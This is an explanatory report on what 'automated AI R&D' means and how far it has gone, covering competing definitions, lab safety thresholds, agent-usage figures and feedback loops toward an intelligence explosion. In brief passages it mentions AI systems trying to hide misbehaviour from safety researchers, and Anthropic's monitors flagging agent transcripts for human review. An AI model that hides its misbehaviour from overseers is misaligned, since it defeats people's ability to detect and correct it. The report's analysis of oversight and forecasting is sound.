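# Where the boundary of AI research and development lies when people claim it is automated

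## How AI systems are developed and what definitions of AI research include

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable. Until recently, people did almost all of it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing automated AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) says the letter's first premise is that these companies are close to fully automating AI R&D.

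How close AI R&D is to full automation depends on what "AI R&D" covers. Building a leading model requires ideas and code, but also chips, buildings, electricity and money, and a person who speaks of full automation may have only the ideas and code in mind. The *research core* is the work of proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing results to improve AI software. A *narrow boundary* includes only the research core. A *broad boundary* also includes some or all of data supply, chips, factories, data centres, finance and legal authority.

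### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developing one starts with hardware. Engineers at companies such as Nvidia design specialised chips, a handful of very expensive factories manufacture them, and builders construct data centres to house tens of thousands of them with the power and cooling they need. This hardware gives the developer *compute*, the capacity to train models, run them and carry out experiments.

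The developer also needs data, which for a language model means enormous quantities of text and code, together with examples written specially by people or generated by older models. The data has to be cleaned and filtered, increasingly by machines. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, describes companies using language models at massive scale to judge and filter training data.

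Researchers also improve the algorithms, which include the design of the neural network and the procedure that adjusts it during training. They test ideas on small models because a full-size run costs too much to risk on an untested one. The compute used for these tests is called *experiment compute*.

The changes that hold up go into the main training run, or pretraining, which can use thousands of chips for weeks or months. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Engineers watch for failures throughout. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, calls this monitoring particularly tricky because it relies on rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

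Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well, and later training turns it into something people can use. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This requires practice environments, and one company employee told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have built himself.

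Evaluation and release come last. Staff test what the model can do and whether it is dangerous. The company usually uses the model internally before selling it, and that use can include helping to build the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, then a period of restricted deployment, before the model became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

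### Effective compute and recursive self-improvement

Two developers with identical chips can produce very different models if one has better algorithms. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a developer triples its chips and also finds algorithms that need only a third of the computation for the same result, its effective compute grows ninefold. The measure is useful for deciding where the boundary of AI research lies because it separates researchers' contributions to progress from the effect of buying more chips.

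Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement. It is currently a matter of degree. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI says AI agents now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician and contemporary of Alan Turing, who described it in an essay written in 1964 and published in 1965. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can. That better machine could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted by Toner and colleagues).

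Good's short argument depends entirely on design. His premise provides a superior designer, but somebody or something still has to build what it designs. That hardly matters for software, since a new training procedure is ready to run once the code exists, but it matters a great deal for a chip, which has to be manufactured.

### What researchers count as AI R&D

Toner and colleagues define AI R&D broadly, as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". They include collecting data, developing algorithms and training procedures, creating tools for models to use, and designing and manufacturing improved hardware, to the extent that the hardware contributes to better AI. Full automation means that AI systems drive the entire process, which, read literally, includes chip manufacturing.

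A few pages later, the same report gives a narrower definition that divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and put datasets together. The report calls these the "core functions". Raising money, hiring, buying or renting hardware, managing it and managing office space are separate functions that the core depends on. Under this definition, making a better chip is AI R&D but buying one is not. The distinction is defensible, though it seems odd at first, because making a better chip is a technical advance.

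Data centres are harder to classify. Managing hardware is a supporting function in that list, but Toner and colleagues give operating data centres as an example of an R&D activity that AI might fail to automate. The example comes from their sketch of how automation might stall, which draws on Amdahl's law, the rule from computer science that speeding up some parts of a system helps less and less once the other parts limit its overall speed. In that scenario, they write, full automation does not happen. Anyone who cites the report for a definition should therefore say which passage they mean.

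Chan and colleagues consistently define AI research and development narrowly, as a pipeline of four activities: generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Designing experiments includes writing code and generating or collecting datasets. They mention chips only as the hardware that runs the experiments. They use "automation" for anything from using AI as a source of hypotheses to deploying teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole pipeline.

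Their definition is wider than CSET's in one respect, though, because it covers safety and security research as well as capabilities research. Under it, a company that had automated all its capabilities research but kept a human team looking for deception in its models would still have people doing AI R&D. A cautious company might keep that team the longest. Chan and colleagues point out that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour.

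Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, define full automation almost as CSET does, as AI systems running the entire AI R&D process. (Saif Khan co-wrote both reports.) They don't list what the process includes, but they say that models of R&D automation typically assume two kinds of ability, software engineering and "research taste", which is judgement about which experiments are worth trying. A process that requires only those two abilities is the research core, even if it is described as "entire".

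### Cotra's removal test

These definitions all list activities, whereas the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, defines full automation by output. She considers AI R&D fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its members of technical staff (the industry's usual title for researchers and engineers) and its rate of technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the figure "pretty arbitrary" and notes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast.

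The general form of the question is the *removal test*, which measures how much progress would slow if a stated group of people stopped working. One advantage over a list of activities is that the speaker has to name the group. The test also allows for people who still contribute something. A company could employ hundreds of researchers and still count as automated if it could progress nearly as fast without them.

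Cotra uses farming to show how far most industries are from being able to run without people. Tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, and yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines. But without people, output would fall by 100%, because the machines would sit idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. For the same reason, heavy use of AI in research is poor evidence that the research could continue without people.

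She names three points on the way. *Adequacy* is the point at which machines alone can make some progress, however slow. *Parity* is the point at which removing the AI systems would hurt progress more than removing the people. *Supremacy* is the point at which output would rise without people, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a computer. Her 25% definition describes systems somewhat better than parity.

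She then applies the scale separately to AI research and to AI production, by which she means the whole stack of chips, factories, factory equipment and power plants. She expects research to reach supremacy first and production to follow, as AI systems learn physical skills and people manufacture enough robots for them to operate. The separation is useful even to readers who reject these guesses about timing, because research could be fully automated while production is still far from it.

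### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

The leading developers have their own definitions, which they use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research ...", relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline. It reaches the Critical level when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI gives two indicators of this, either of which is sufficient. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks,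 which implies that one took about twenty weeks in 2024.

This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as its foundation in May 2026, and in August *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the framework would evolve but did not replace the thresholds. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on an internal test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, which OpenAI placed below its indicative mark for High. Experienced researchers had taken hours to days to fix the bugs.

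Neither Critical indicator mentions hardware. The agent indicator concerns ability and the lagging one concerns speed, so a laboratory could have superhuman research agents and still miss the fivefold acceleration because a shortage of chips delayed its experiments. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a "superhuman research-scientist" from a model that already beats people at narrow tasks. The complaint seems fair, given that OpenAI has promised to halt further development at this threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

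Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) is more explicit about whom the AI must replace. The threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

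Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the doubling meant twice the progress in capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. A footnote to the policy gives an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If a laboratory automates research but buys hardware at its usual rate, compute still grows only threefold. To double the overall rate, algorithmic efficiency must then grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

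The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, is dated April 17, 2026 in an update to an older announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). It sets critical capability levels, the company's term for abilities that call for its most rigorous safeguards, in machine learning research and development ("ML R&D"). These levels now share a chapter with misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the new version an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement. The name "ML R&D" fits a narrow boundary that excludes chip manufacturing.

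### A laboratory with no human researchers

In a hypothetical laboratory with no human researchers or engineers, AI systems propose the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and plan the next training run. The laboratory still buys each new generation of chips from a supplier whose engineers and factory workers are human, and its human finance department approves the purchases.

| Definition | What AI must do | Does the laboratory qualify? |
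|---|---|---|
| Toner and colleagues, formal definition | Drive the entire process, including the design and manufacture of improved hardware | No, because people design and make the new chips |
| Toner and colleagues, core functions only | The tasks of research scientists and research engineers | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Every part of the pipeline from ideas to analysis, safety research included | Yes, if AI does the safety research too |
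| Fist and colleagues | Run the entire process, through software engineering and research taste | Yes, on the natural reading |
| Cotra | Keep more than 75% of the leading company's pace without technical staff | Only if it leads the field and has kept that pace |
| OpenAI, Critical level | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a generation in a fifth of the time | Yes, if its agents are superhuman; otherwise only at that speed |
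| Anthropic | Replace all research scientists and engineers within five times the cost, or double the rate of progress | Yes, if the cost is low enough or progress has doubled |

Even with no human researchers, the laboratory still fails Cotra's test if its progress fell by 60% when the staff left. The formal CSET definition counts *improved* hardware, so if the laboratory only bought more chips of an existing design, the purchase would look like procurement, a supporting function, and the "no" in the table would be much less certain.

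The removal test can also be applied to the people who make the chips. If they stopped work, the laboratory would be unaffected that day because its data centres would keep running, but the effect over a year or more would be large. In Anthropic's illustrative figures, compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of three to a normal year's growth in effective compute. If compute stopped growing and algorithms improved as before, effective compute would grow threefold instead of ninefold. Because growth multiplies, that is half the previous rate. If benchmark progress follows the same arithmetic, losing the chip makers would slow the laboratory's progress by 50%, twice the loss that Cotra allows for the technical staff. The true loss could be larger, because algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute.

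## The research core: ideas, code, experiments and analysis

Judging how much of AI researchers' work AI has taken over requires a list of what that work includes. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Their accounts fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen acknowledged that chip design could significantly affect AI R&D but excluded it because a narrower question was easier to study. That is a good reason for an interview study to exclude chip design, but it doesn't show that chip design falls outside AI research.

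The interviewees thought that writing prototype code, debugging and watching over training runs would be easy to automate, and that high-level planning and interpreting results would be hard. They were unsure about making established systems more efficient. Two optimists predicted that within five years AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would turn a researcher's plain-language description into working code and experiments. At the other extreme, one researcher called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. All eight expected automation over those five years to concentrate on implementation.

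### Epoch AI's list of tasks

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a much finer list, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after a database that economists use to track automation across about 1,000 American jobs. The closest job in O\*NET is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and its first task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks. Epoch split a task when two of its parts might plausibly be automated at very different times, and divided the work especially finely where it depends on research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

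They wanted the list partly because benchmarks cover so little of the job. Anthropic's 2026 paper *When AI Builds Itself* describes a test of whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is only one task, and Epoch points out that a researcher may have to coordinate five projects in a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success.

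The list has six categories. The last column of the table marks where each one touches something other than software.

| Category | What it covers | Reach beyond software |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Dividing up compute |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | None |
| Build | Code and datasets | Obtaining data |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models | Keeping clusters of chips working |
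| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | The use of released models |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | None |

Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1 it is an occasional convenience, and at 2 it speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives. At 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective.

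These ratings describe who does the work now, so they can't answer Cotra's question of how much progress would slow if people left. Suppose an AI system leads a task and an engineer approves its output. The task gets a 4 whether she almost never changes anything or catches a serious mistake every week, but her leaving would have little effect in the first case and could make the work fail in the second.

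### Where the list goes beyond software

Epoch divides the "run" category into three parts. The first is monitoring training and evaluation runs and fixing those that go wrong. The second is hardware infrastructure operations, which means keeping large clusters healthy, well used and quick to recover. The third is keeping the systems that serve finished models stable.

Hardware operations are the clearest departure from pure software. They need to be automated if the claim is that research would continue after every technical employee had left, but not if the claim is only that AI can do the research, because human technicians can look after the clusters while AI systems plan and analyse the experiments. Research also depends on serving models, even though that looks like a commercial job, because research agents are themselves models and stop working if nobody keeps them running.

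Chip allocation is another borderline case. Dividing a fixed stock of chips among competing experiments is a research judgement, and a good one can save months, but deciding how many chips to buy is a financial decision that Epoch's category need not include. For datasets, using AI to generate and filter text stays within software, whereas commissioning new examples from human experts brings in outside labour.

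Company figures also depend on who the company counts as a researcher. OpenAI's figures cover any member of its research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. This is a wider group than the research scientists and research engineers named in Anthropic's safety policy.

### How much of the work AI does at OpenAI

The three-to-one ratio of agent work to human work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6. In mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but before June there had been fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

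An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. A researcher who leaves four agents running through the day adds four agent-workdays to the total, even if she throws away the output of three of them. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of the research.

Spending has grown even faster. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase reflects a switch to more expensive models. Use has also grown outside research. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that between November 2025 and June 2026 monthly output, measured in tokens (the fragments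 of text that a model produces), rose more than 50-fold for OpenAI's median researcher and 13-fold for its median employee in a legal role.

OpenAI used Epoch's categories to sort the tokens its research agents produced. In January 2026, most went into research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

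That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because planning would account for few tokens even if AI did all of it. Choosing which of three training recipes to scale up might take one page of text, while implementing the choice takes thousands of lines of code. OpenAI's description of its own practice is better evidence. The company says people still choose the direction of research, select which ideas and results to follow up, and decide on scaling, pausing and deployment.

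The follow-up of November 18, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), concentrates on where agents' performance is uneven. EconoTimes gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
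| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August 1 to October 18) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% (August 1 to October 18) |

The doubling in the first row is a large change for seven months, but some of it may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the figures don't isolate the agents' ability. The figures also cover only delegated work. Agents could complete every delegated task, for a success rate of 100%, while people still chose the research direction.

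The gap between 79% and 25% is roughly what Owen's interviewees would have predicted. They considered monitoring one of the easier tasks and were unsure about performance engineering, which is similar to making a model run cheaply for millions of users.

Their other prediction, that ideas would come from people for longer, is holding up less well. Researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", and that one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. A handful of interviews can't show how common AI-generated ideas are, but they make it hard to argue that AI contributes only code.

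OpenAI also asked 101 people a hypothetical question that comes close to a removal test. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier agents. The headcount version specified three months of access. If 40% is about the most respondents would accept, they think losing all their colleagues would be worse than losing the agents, which puts their teams short of parity on Cotra's scale. The figure is still high, given that the median researcher used these tools only modestly at the start of the year.

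### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has used Epoch's scale to build an index of its own work. It published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 nodes. Its model Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

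By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the "collaborates" level or above, so most of Anthropic's AI R&D was at level 3, where Claude does large chunks of the work under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5. In one example of Claude-led work, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

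It is a little uncomfortable that Claude graded Claude, but the weighting is a bigger problem for anyone using the index to judge how close full automation is. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, and Owen's interviewees said high-level planning takes relatively little of their time but is crucial to a project's success. The index could therefore pass 90% while people still made nearly all the most important decisions.

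Speed is a separate question from who does the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's safety policy, although the policy concerns overall capabilities and sets further conditions. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is about right, the pace of progress has nearly doubled in a laboratory where no measured work is fully autonomous.

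### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI says it has reached its goal, set in autumn 2025, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is close to what Owen's two optimists predicted, but about three years earlier than they expected.

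The definition allows for an intern that needs help and sometimes fails. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. As of October, agents still failed to finish about two thirds of tasks of that length unaided. OpenAI may have chosen the word "intern" because a person with that record would need a good deal of supervision.

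OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that can "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. On Epoch's scale, the intern corresponds roughly to level 3 and the researcher to level 4. OpenAI could therefore meet this goal with people still approving the results and without automating any part of the chip supply.

### Tasks that AI would skip or add

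Epoch based its list on how people do research now. It suggests that AI systems may not need to write a memo summarising their key takeaways, for example, if they can share what they know in other ways. A laboratory could then automate its research without automating that task, and the memo's low rating would make the laboratory look further from full automation than it was.

Automation also creates work, such as reviewing what agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further examination and send the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers. Checking AI-generated results is another growing job. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

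A footnote raises a more radical possibility, that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. In that case the ratings could stay low while AI R&D advanced quickly. A score of 5 on every task is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for full automation.

### How the slowest tasks limit the rest

By Amdahl's law, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. If coding is half the work, making it instant would only double the pace. Kwa applies this reasoning to Anthropic's reported productivity gains, in an analysis that some of his colleagues at METR dispute. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would run only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come partly from tasks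 that people and AI still do together.

A small task can become a major bottleneck when AI speeds up the work around it. Suppose that planning takes 5% of researchers' hours and AI makes everything else ten times faster. Research then runs almost seven times as fast, and planning takes up about a third of the remaining hours. Further improvements to coding agents help less and less, while even a modest improvement in planning helps a lot.

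Human review has already become the constraint on code at Anthropic as Claude has written more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

OpenAI says compute also limits progress and may become more important as other limits diminish. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as use of Codex also grew. But OpenAI's supply of compute had grown significantly since 2025 too, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from better agents and how much from more chips.

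## Three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production

Research agents can make better use of existing chips, but to add to the supply, AI would have to design better chips or operate the machines that make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats these as three separate feedback loops through which AI could produce better AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI.

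In the *software loop*, AI improves training algorithms, generates training data and finds better ways to use finished models, while the chips can stay the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the effect as a growing workforce, in which better AI systems amount to more researchers, who produce better AI systems.

In the *chip technology loop*, AI does the intellectual work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto them. Developers use the better chips to train more capable models and run more copies of them, and those models design the next chips.

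The *chip production loop* increases the number of chips. Robots mine and transport raw materials, build factories and run them. The extra chips support more AI, which designs better robots, which build more factories.

| Loop | Whose work AI takes over | What each turn adds | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI researchers and engineers, such as all of OpenAI's technical staff | Better algorithms, data and methods | About three months to train a model |
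| Chip technology | Researchers across the chip industry | Better chips | Months to adapt factories, then many months to print enough chips |
| Chip production | Everyone who builds and runs chip factories, including their suppliers | More chips | Years to build a factory |

The delays are approximate. Some software improvements need no new training run and take far less than three months. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but a few chips make little difference to a developer that already owns tens of thousands. Davidson and colleagues note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year, which suggests that printing as many chips as already exist takes about twelve months. Improvements to ASML's machines take longer to have an effect than new designs from Nvidia, because someone has to build the machines and install them in factories first.

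### How the loops combine

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip research is harder to learn because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't develop AI, and because its experiments happen in the physical world. They expect chip production to come last because it also requires advanced robots.

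They expect each loop to keep running when the next one starts, which gives three kinds of intelligence explosion. A *software intelligence explosion* needs only the software loop, an *AI-technology intelligence explosion* also needs the chip technology loop, and a *full-stack intelligence explosion* needs all three.

| Explosion | Work AI must automate | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
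|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software research | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Software and chip research | About 75% | About 18 orders of magnitude |
| Full-stack | Software research, chip research and chip production | About 90% | About 23 orders of magnitude |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the increases in the last column range from a factor of a trillion (10¹²) to a factor of a hundred billion trillion (10²³).

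The wider the explosion, the more likely it is to accelerate once AI does all the work, but getting AI to do all the work is hardest for a full-stack explosion, the widest of the three. The percentages apply only if AI has already automated the work in the second column, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so they are not forecasts that the explosions will happen.

An AI-technology explosion still needs people to do physical work. Forethought's definition of chip technology covers only the intellectual work, so people could still run the test equipment and install new machines in factories. Someone who says that AI has automated chip research may mean only that AI does the intellectual work.

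### Why evidence about one loop doesn't settle the next

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on how much work their agents do are evidence about the software loop, but provide very little evidence about whether AI could replace the engineers at ASML. The two companies don't have those engineers' data, and the engineers' ideas take much longer to test than ideas about software. Even if AI completely automated software research, it might not be able to automate chip research, and automating chip research might not accelerate progress in chips.

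The second question is how much each loop returns for the effort put in. Progress should jump when AI first takes over a loop, but it keeps accelerating only if each doubling of effort more than doubles the output. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate the returns for each loop separately in a companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025).

The evidence on software falls on both sides of the threshold of one doubling of efficiency per doubling of research effort. The figure is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, and about 1.4 for training image classifiers. After adjusting for gains in capability and for limited experiment compute, the note bases the 50% on an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

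Chip technology has a better record, with each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research recently producing about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Davidson and colleagues reduce this to three because AI would supply only the intellectual labour, which they assume is 60% of the inputs. They then raise it to six because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, and lower it to four because the easiest improvements come first. Only the initial figure of five comes from historical data. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that this loop could sustain acceleration by itself at only about 65%, because some experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits.

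Their argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if the extra robots also help to improve robot technology, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could weaken the effect, although innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. They put the chance for this loop alone at about 80%.

The returns from different loops add together, so a wider explosion could still occur after software alone has failed to produce one. Suppose a doubling of effort yields 0.7 doublings in software and 0.6 in chip technology. Neither loop can sustain acceleration alone, but their combined 1.3 is enough. A laboratory could therefore automate all its research, see its progress slow again, and still be part of an explosion years later.

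Davidson and colleagues expect the strengths of the three loops to be correlated, so the loops could also fail together. All three are weaker if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, and both chip loops are weaker if extra compute doesn't produce more intelligence. The chance that at least one loop could sustain acceleration by itself is 90% in the table, compared with 96.5% if the loops were independent.

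The note's authors call it rough, and its percentages are best read as showing how optimistic they are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a model with separate software, hardware and data sectors as future work.

### How far each loop could go

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains the last column of the table. The software estimate starts from human learning, which it puts at about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations over a lifetime. It assumes that training an AI system at the level of top human experts would initially take 10²⁹, so matching human efficiency would save five orders of magnitude. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add another four to ten. The total is nine to fifteen, and Forethought takes the midpoint, 12. (The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says 13, but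 the rest of the paper uses 12.)

Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If an operation erases about ten bits, a chip could perform at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with roughly 10¹³ today. That leaves room for about six orders of magnitude of improvement, but current chip technology could deliver only about two. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

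Forethought's estimate for chip production is based on energy. At the time of the estimate, AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share a hundredfold and using solar power on Earth to increase the world's energy supply 3,000-fold would allow 300,000 times as much computing, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add nine more orders of magnitude and bring the full-stack total to 32.

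Some of these three numbers are more certain than others. Physicists know how much energy the sun gives off, but nobody knows how efficiently a machine could learn. Forethought supports its software estimate partly by arguing that people spend little of their lives on focused study. But people learn much of what they know about the world in infancy, and evolution has had a very long time to improve how infants learn. If infant learning is already close to maximum efficiency, the software estimate of 12 is too high.

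Even a few orders of magnitude more effective compute would matter, since Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase has recently produced an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At the tenfold annual growth they report, four such advances would take twelve years. They think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day, and at that rate the same four advances would take forty days.

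The case for such speeds in software rests on improvements that developers can make without retraining a model, and the paper expects returns on those to diminish. For chip production, it cites fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says such arguments prove that physical things can double very fast, but are weak evidence about AI. It considers Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system better evidence, since an economy with abundant robot labour could double the system in weeks. Epoch AI knows of no other public analysis that starts from explicit assumptions about AI and works out how long a particular technology would take. Nobody seems to have done such an analysis for a chip factory.

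Davidson and colleagues describe three possible scenarios. In the gradual scenario, software and chip research aren't enough on their own, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 before becoming extremely fast. In the bumpy scenario, software improves a thousandfold and then slows, and there is a long wait while the physical economy catches up. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. Strategists had paid little attention to the two slower scenarios, in which significantly superhuman AI arrives only after a long industrial expansion.

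### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra uses two divisions, AI research and AI production, where Forethought uses three. On Planned Obsolescence, she sets three milestones for each division, six in total. She has no separate category for chip design. If AI took over all the research and design work at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the rest of the chip industry while people still ran the factories, Forethought would count the chip technology loop as automated, but Cotra would count only partial progress in production.

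| Milestone | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI makes some research progress with no people | Machines keep some production going with no people |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people | Losing the AI would cut production more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without people | Production would rise without people |

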